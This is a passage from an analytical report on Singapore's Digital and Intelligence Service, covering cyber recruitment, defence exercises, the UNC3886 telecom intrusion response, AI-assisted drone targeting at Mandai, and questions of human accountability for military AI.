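Kenneth Tiong, a Workers' Party MP, criticised how the DIS recruits in February 2026. In *Speech by Kenneth Tiong On MINDEF*, Tiong (2026) said that its programmes train soldiers to be cyber defenders, but that it had "no dedicated pathway for cyber professionals to become soldiers". The people who can trace a state-backed intruder mostly work for private security firms, and he argued that fitness standards, basic training, rigid careers and low pay keep them out of the DIS. He said such rules suit infantry but not "a forty-year-old penetration tester".

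His model was Britain's Cyber Direct Entry Scheme, and most of his details are accurate. A British government announcement, *Fast-track armed forces recruitment launched to boost UK cyber defence*, confirms that the scheme cut basic training from ten weeks to about one month. Official guidance, *Cyber Direct Entry Scheme*, lists starting pay of over £40,000, with up to £25,000 more for skills, and does not require formal qualifications. Tiong overstated the scheme's flexibility when he said that Britain had waived its fitness and medical standards, since the guidance only allows recruiters to apply for waivers.

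He also left out two limits that weaken the comparison. The 2026 places were open to people aged 18 to 39, according to *First fast-track cyber defenders now protecting UK from daily digital threats* (2025), so his forty-year-old would be too old to apply. Recruits also join below officer rank and should not expect to become officers, which is a poor offer to an experienced professional. The scheme is also small, new and unproven, with about 30 people in its first class. A commander quoted by the Royal Navy (2025) called it "a good test for future models of lateral entry".

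Singapore is also less closed than Tiong suggested. In 2022 MINDEF opened recruitment of digital C4 Experts to mid-career applicants and offered short-term employment. Choo mentioned a man who left the air force after nearly a decade, retrained in cybersecurity and returned as a C4 Expert in the DIS. A 40-year-old penetration tester could presumably also apply to be a Defence Cyber Expert and remain a civilian. However, the returning airman already had military experience, and none of these routes has the adapted entry standards and published pay that Tiong wanted.

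Chan replied that many NSmen had built up cyber skills in private companies and that the sectoral teams would make better use of them. He did not say whether MINDEF would consider direct entry. His answer is partly reasonable, since conscription gives Singapore a claim on professionals whom Britain has to recruit. But Tiong was asking for full-time staff from the whole industry. NSmen keep their civilian jobs, and the pool leaves out women, who are not conscripted, and immigrants who never served.

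### Exercises and the cyber range

The DIS practises with civilian agencies mainly in the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise, which it has run with the CSA every year since 2022. The 2025 exercise involved more than 250 people from the two organisers and 33 other organisations, who defended against simulated attacks on services such as power and transport. The planners used an AI tool to suggest routes an attacker might take, then turned the suggestions into realistic scenarios.

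DCCOM also trains with foreign forces at home and abroad. In February 2026, Singapore hosted Defence Cyber Marvel, a British Army exercise with more than 2,500 participants from 29 nations (MINDEF, *Singapore's Digital and Intelligence Service Participates in Multilateral Cyber Defence Exercise*, 2026). In April, Singapore and Latvia jointly led a team at Locked Shields, a NATO-affiliated exercise for 41 nations (MINDEF, *Digital and Intelligence Service Concludes Participation in Multinational Exercise Locked Shields 2026*, 2026).

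Much of the training at home depends on CyTEC, a centre the SAF set up in 2015. It is a cyber range, a set of mock networks where defenders can face attacks without harming real systems. In February 2026 MINDEF renamed the centre from the Cyber Defence Test and Evaluation Centre to the Cyber Defence Test and Experimentation Centre. The upgraded centre is to copy real networks more closely, run larger scenarios with the help of AI, and let foreign partners connect remotely. Its staff have also tried using AI agents in digital forensics to look for anomalies and take over repetitive steps.

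The upgrade seems to be behind schedule. In 2023 MINDEF said it would turn CyTEC into a bigger SAF digital range and finish the work in 2026. By 2026 it said only that the first phase would be operational that year.

### Operation CYBER GUARDIAN

The best-documented use of the DIS so far began in March 2025, when government agencies joined the telecoms companies to hunt for intruders. The fullest account is the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA)'s *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026). The attacker, UNC3886, targeted all four major operators: M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. The CSA calls UNC3886 an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled group that stays hidden in a network for a long time.

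In one case, the group used a zero-day to get past a firewall at the edge of an operator's network. It stole a small amount of technical data, which the CSA believes was mostly about how the networks are built. In another case, it installed rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence and preserve access. Defenders had to search whole networks because they could not trust the machines' output.

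The CSA did not say who was behind the group. TelecomLead's *Singapore reveals cyber attack targeting Singtel, StarHub, M1 and Simba Telecom* notes that Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, had linked the group to China, and that Beijing denies such accusations.

The operators found the intruders and told IMDA and the CSA. The response lasted more than eleven months and involved over 100 defenders from six agencies: the CSA, IMDA, the DIS, the Government Technology Agency, the Internal Security Department and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, a technical agency under MINDEF. The defenders closed the intruders' entry points and extended monitoring. The intruders had reached a few critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt service, and the CSA found no evidence that they had taken customer records.

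The government's tone has since become more confident. In February 2026 the CSA said its efforts had helped contain the attacks "so far" and warned that the group might try to get back in. In a later summary, *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape*, it described an "attempted cyber intrusion" that the operation had "successfully contained". The February statement is more accurate, since the group got in and took data.

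Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, gave the clearest description of the DIS's part in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026). An IMDA specialist and Eugene Tay, a military expert from the Cyber Protection Group, led teams that studied the affected networks and hunted for the intruders. MINDEF had designed the group for this work and had announced the group only that same month. The operation is good evidence that the SAF can lend capable people to a civilian agency at short notice.

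It is much weaker evidence for a separate service. Teo credited the close cooperation largely to a classified doctrine that set out who does what in a cyber incident. The agencies wrote it in 2020, two years before the DIS existed, and Tay's career scheme is older still. A joint command with the same people and doctrine could probably have sent the same team. The DIS may have had more or better specialists by 2025 than the old units would have had, but the CSA did not disclose how many of the 100 defenders came from the DIS.

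Tiong concluded instead that six agencies had to take part because none of them, including the DIS, had enough expertise alone. He may be right about the shortage, but the doctrine provided for a joint response from the start, which explains the number of agencies just as well.

The operation also tested Ng's claim that the SAF would be responsible for dealing with attacks from abroad. The CSA and IMDA eventually gave the government's account, with Teo as the minister who spoke. Teo told the companies that run critical infrastructure that they were the ones "at the frontlines", although Ng had once described the DIS as the force on the front line.

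## Data and AI in SAF operations

Ministers describe the SAF of 2040 as a "networked" force. In such a force, a unit that finds a target can pass it to another unit, often in a different service, that is better placed to hit it. The related term "data-centric" means that what drones, radars and soldiers observe should go into shared systems, in a form any unit's software can use, instead of staying with whoever collected it. The SAF demonstrated both ideas on 9 April 2026, when Prime Minister Lawrence Wong visited Mandai Hill Camp. Jong (2026), in *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong observes SAF's sense-strike integrated capabilities*, described the visit for PIONEER in enough detail to follow a target through the system.

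### From drone to strike

The Army's 6th Singapore Division, which is also Headquarters Sense and Strike, hosted Wong. The headquarters brings together finding targets ("sense") and attacking them ("strike").

The search starts with drones. At Mandai, a single operator controlled a swarm of micro-drones, which spread out in a grid to watch a wide area. The division also flies larger drones such as the Veloce 15, which has a wingspan of 3.7 metres and is partly the work of conscripts from the 11th C4I Battalion. Colonel Philip Khoo, the division's chief of staff, said drones can keep constant watch over a city, where buildings create blind spots. Their main weakness is jamming, which can cut them off from the operator or block the GPS signals they navigate by. Having one operator for many drones reduces the number of people needed, but losing one radio link could leave the division unable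 to watch a large area.

Software then combines the feeds from several drones into one picture, a process called fusion. Wong also watched a system build three-dimensional maps from drone footage. Fusion can fail in ways harder to notice than a lost link. If two drones' position readings are slightly off, the software may count one truck twice or place it on the wrong street. If a feed drops out, the picture may keep showing a vehicle that has already left.

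Next, AI and computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) turn the combined data into what Jong called "actionable targets". An error at this stage could kill the wrong people. The software can miss a rocket launcher under a net, or mistake a delivery lorry for one, especially in scenes unlike the images it was trained on. A city has so many civilian vehicles that even a low error rate would produce many false alarms.

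Someone then has to decide whether to attack, and with what. Jong does not say who this was at Mandai, or whether that person saw the original video or only the software's conclusion. The division also conducted live firing in October 2025 at Exercise Wallaby, the SAF's largest unilateral overseas exercise. MINDEF said in its fact sheet that the firing would validate "joint targeting processes and fire control procedures". This suggests people follow set rules before anyone fires, but MINDEF did not describe the rules or name the officer who gives approval. Neither account implies that the software can order a strike by itself.

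In the last step, the Army's HIMARS rocket launchers or the Air Force's AH-64D Apache helicopters attack the target. At Mandai, two Apaches made a simulated attack using intelligence from the swarm. The choice of weapon affects how easily someone can catch an earlier mistake. An Apache crew can usually look at the target through its own sensors before firing. A HIMARS crew fires from many kilometres away at the coordinates it receives, so it relies on others to have identified and located the target correctly.

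The changes Headquarters Sense and Strike brings are mostly organisational. Captain Ang Han Wei, an NSman who leads a team there, recalled that he used to need "a fair bit of coordination" to borrow drones and weapons for a mission. The headquarters now brings together skilled people with access to both, which he said had made the process dramatically more efficient, though he gave no times. Its staff also come from more than one service. Khoo, for example, is an Apache pilot working in an Army division. But an enemy who disabled this one headquarters, or its communications, could disrupt every step at once.

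### What the SAF has published from its exercises

The overseas exercises are a harder test than the Mandai demonstration for visitors. At Wallaby, the Army fired HIMARS for the first time at the Shoalwater Bay training area in Queensland, and F-16s and Apaches fired together, according to The Star's *Singapore Armed Forces showcase air-land integration at Exercise Wallaby 2025* (2025). More than 100 engineers from the defence science agencies and industry worked alongside the troops.

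Exercise Forging Sabre is the SAF's main exercise for finding and striking targets. The SAF has held it every two years since 2005, and the tenth took place in Idaho in September 2025 with more than 800 people. De Souza (2025), in *Ex Forging Sabre Ramps Up Use of Unmanned Assets*, reported that the number of drones had risen from 11 in 2023 to 24. Most were commercial models new to the exercise. Ten of them, called Ascent Spirit, carried a module from the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) that let them search for targets as an autonomous swarm. Four Skydio X10s could navigate without GPS, which partly protects them against jamming, but they still need a communications link to report what they detect.

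These figures count equipment and people, so they give little indication of performance. In its fact sheet on the exercise, MINDEF said the SAF would show that it could keep operating under electronic warfare, including jamming. But neither De Souza's report nor MINDEF's release on the defence minister's visit gives the time from detection to strike, the share of targets the software identified correctly, or what happened when links failed. The SAF has good reason to keep this information secret, because an enemy could use it. As a result, outsiders know that the SAF has practised these methods with live weapons, but not how well they work.

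In MINDEF's *Exercise Forging Sabre 2025 Showcases the SAF's Adaptability and Hones Multi-level Integration* (2025), Chan said engineers were changing systems during the exercise instead of waiting for the next one, and called this ability the SAF's "winning edge". He is probably right that it matters, since both sides in Ukraine keep changing their drones and their defences against them. But quick changes are riskier in a program that identifies targets, where a bad update could get people killed, than in a planning app, where it wastes time.

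### The DIS's part

In these exercises, the DIS mostly supplied intelligence. MINDEF's *Factsheet* (2023) on the previous Forging Sabre listed only Air Force and Army equipment. The 2025 list added the DIS, whose analysts assessed threats for the Air Force's strike missions.

The DIS had a more technical role at Wallaby, where it put computer vision models on unmanned platforms to detect and classify objects, and used mapping tools to analyse terrain and simulate missions. Its programmers also worked beside its intelligence analysts. The same kind of computer vision software found targets at Mandai, but Jong does not say who built that version.

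The DIS's main group of software engineers is the Digital Ops-Tech Centre (DOTC), part of SAFC4DC. In 2022 MINDEF wanted the centre to be a "quick response force" for new operational needs. Its head, Colonel David Kok, recalled in MINDEF's *The Digital Ops-Tech Centre Enhances In-House Software Engineering for the SAF* (2024) that it began as a small team in late 2022 and was operational by 2024.

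The centre's best-known product is Pinpoint, a cloud platform where soldiers and civil servants store, search and share photographs and videos. It launched in March 2024, and by the end of October more than 300 military units and government agencies had joined. DOTC also offers Trackr, which records activities and calculates statistics from them; Pressify, which summarises and translates information; and Telepost, which sends messages to personnel through Telegram.

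This is useful office software, but its work is very different from finding targets. Even when the centre first joined Forging Sabre in 2025, it brought a version of Pinpoint, which sorted footage for a unit that produces media for information operations (DOTC, 2025). Engineers in Singapore updated the software during the exercise. The centre may well have classified projects too, in which case its work is less clerical than the public list suggests.

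The DIS set up the SAF AI Centre, also in SAFC4DC, in August 2024, according to *AI Developer*, a DOTC job advertisement. The centre's developers are supposed to learn what all four services need, build models for them and fit these into software the services already use. Neither the advertisement nor MINDEF's 2025 fact sheet on the command names a project, so it is hard to judge how much progress the centre has made.

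MINDEF has disclosed more about partners. In May 2023 the DIS signed an agreement with AI Singapore, the national AI programme (MINDEF, *AI Singapore and the Digital and Intelligence Service Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2023). The DIS wanted to use AI Singapore's apprenticeships and joint projects to apply large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Defence Minister Ng Eng Hen later mentioned DIS arrangements with Google, Microsoft and two Singaporean companies, and a contract between MINDEF, DSTA and Oracle to develop a cloud system (*Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at the Inauguration*, 2025). He also warned against being "enticed by hype or false hope" from companies with a lot to sell, and said the DIS's job was to guide the SAF in choosing the right tools.

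That advisory role carries some authority. In June 2022 MINDEF announced a chief digitalisation officer for the whole SAF, who would report to the Chief of Defence Force, write the digital strategy, set priorities for resources and choose the measures of progress. The post is now closely tied to the DIS. The Singapore Government Directory's *Digital and Intelligence Service HQ* page lists Colonel Tan Xi Jie as both SAF Chief Digitalisation Officer and head of Joint Digital and C4, the department that develops technical standards for the SAF's digital products. The commander of SAFC4DC, Guo Jinghua, was the DIS's own chief digitalisation officer in 2023.

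The 2022 announcement did not specify the measures of progress, but it included one measured saving. Engineers used to test the skid control system on F-15SG fighters by spinning a wheel speed detector by hand with a pneumatic drill. Air Force engineers built a kit that does this automatically, which cut the team's annual man-hours by 83 per cent. MINDEF did not give the number of hours, so the total saving could be small. The kit is ordinary automation, not AI, and the Air Force built it before the DIS existed.

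### AI and drones outside the DIS

The other services have their own units for the technology they fight with. The Air Force's Unmanned Aerial Systems Warfare and Tactics Centre, which Ng announced in March 2025, develops drone tactics and connects drones with the rest of the SAF. It includes the unit that tried out the commercial drones at Forging Sabre. The Army's Drone Accelerator for Rapid Equipping (DARE) is meant to spread the use of drones and unmanned ground vehicles across Army units.

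The Navy has gone furthest in using unmanned systems daily. Its unmanned vessels patrol the Singapore Strait with cameras, radar and a 12.7mm gun. Ng said they can warn other vessels with lights, sirens and loudspeakers and "when justified, they can fire shots". He did not say who decides when firing is justified, but he called the gun "remote", which suggests that a person controls it.

Each service also has an innovation body. When an MP asked in August 2026 how many innovation laboratories the SAF had, Chan gave no number but described these bodies, with RAiD (RSAF Agile innovation Digital), the Air Force's software team, as his main example. RAiD built QualiFly, which moved the qualification process for Air Force engineers online and cut it from six months to four. The team also modified apps with DSTA at Forging Sabre. Chen's *Singapore Air Force Uses 'Software As Capability' In Strike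 Exercise* dates RAiD to 2021, so the Air Force was writing its own software before the DIS began.

Two agencies under MINDEF do much of the most advanced work. DSTA buys and develops equipment and makes the parts work together, while DSO National Laboratories does defence research. DSTA supplied more than 20 new applications for Wallaby in 2025, in areas such as robotics, AI and defence against drones. Chan credited the two agencies with turning ideas into capabilities, citing a drone swarm at Wallaby that quickly built 3D maps of the battlefield. DSO and MINDEF's technology directorate have also worked with AI Singapore on a research competition whose themes included "Robust AI".

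DSTA and DSO are also MINDEF's partners in its best-documented project on generative AI, which produces text and other content. Mistral AI's *MINDEF augments decision support capabilities with Mistral* (2026) describes how the partners are adapting the French company's models and developing new ones to help commanders with tasks such as mission planning. The announcement does not name the DIS. The arrangement brings useful expertise, but it will be awkward if the SAF comes to rely on it, because Chan (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing at IGNITE Innovation Symposium*, insisted that the SAF must never be "held ransom" by a single vendor.

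The DIS leads the SAF's work on AI strategy and common standards through the chief digitalisation officer. It also supplies shared software and runs the networks that the other services' systems need. But it does not, at least publicly, lead the use of AI in combat. The Army runs the headquarters that links drones to weapons, the Air Force develops drone tactics, and DSTA and DSO build much of the technology. The DIS contributes intelligence and some of the computer vision. The evidence therefore suggests that the DIS is more a supplier of shared tools than the leader of the SAF's use of AI, though AI may be most useful to it in intelligence work that outsiders cannot see.

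This division of labour is mostly sensible, because a pilot or gunner knows better than a programmer what would help in a fight. It also suggests that Giam's fear of a digital silo, in which the other services leave everything digital to the DIS, has not come true. The likelier problem now is that software teams in several services and two agencies could duplicate each other's tools or build tools that cannot exchange data. The chief digitalisation officer's standards are supposed to prevent this, and they may matter more to the networked force than any product the DIS makes.

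### Who answers for the machine

Under four preliminary principles that MINDEF has had since 2021, AI in defence should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. These principles are too general to settle a case like Mandai. They do not specify how many mistakes a reliable system may make, or how closely an officer must check a target before approving a strike.

On 20 July 2026, Joseph Leong, MINDEF's Permanent Secretary (Defence), spoke at a dinner for the fourth Digital Defence Symposium, a meeting in Singapore of more than 300 officials and experts from 35 countries. In *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, Leong (2026) said that technology was moving from being just a tool "to an actor in its own right". He meant AI agents in particular, which can "evaluate, decide and execute" without waiting for a person at each step. In cyber defence, he said, agents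 already hunt for malware and read millions of log entries. He warned that the same technology lets one attacker do in minutes what used to take a team months.

Leong asked who is accountable as militaries automate more tasks, including "lethal tasks". He answered that people and institutions must be, because machines cannot carry responsibility, and that senior officials and commanders cannot leave the problem to IT teams.

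His answer is right but incomplete, because it does not explain how people would be held accountable when a strike goes wrong. At Mandai, the blame might belong to the drone operator, the developers of the recognition software, the officer who approved the attack or the commander who decided to rely on the system. If the SAF has not settled this in advance, each can blame another. Leong's firmest commitments were on cyber security. He promised that Singapore would work with its neighbours in 2027 to put 11 United Nations norms for state behaviour in cyberspace into practice, and that the DIS would help run a regional cyber exercise. On military AI, he mainly pointed to international discussions.

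Nicholas Fang, who runs a defence consultancy, argued that same month in *AI will change warfare but people remain core to SAF* (Fang, 2026) that the SAF must improve the relationship between "man and machine". His claim that people remain central is easy to accept if it means that the SAF still needs skilled people. Third Sergeant S Himeshan, a conscript who flies the Veloce 15, told Jong that learning to operate a drone was "like playing a game", but that flying one on a mission took rigorous training and the ability to adapt under pressure.

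Whether people will stay in control of the decisions is less certain, and depends on how much time they have and what they can see. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target, and sees only a label on a map, is making the decision in name only. The system at Mandai is attractive because it is fast, but its speed also makes this more likely.

The people in that position may also become more junior. In November 2026, Chan told graduating specialists (the SAF's sergeants) and military experts that future commanders would lead smaller units and carry greater responsibilities as warfare becomes more decentralised and networked (AsiaOne, *SAF commanders must shoulder greater responsibilities as warfare evolves*, 2026). If some of them will approve targets that software has found, the SAF will have to teach them what to check before approving one and when to refuse.
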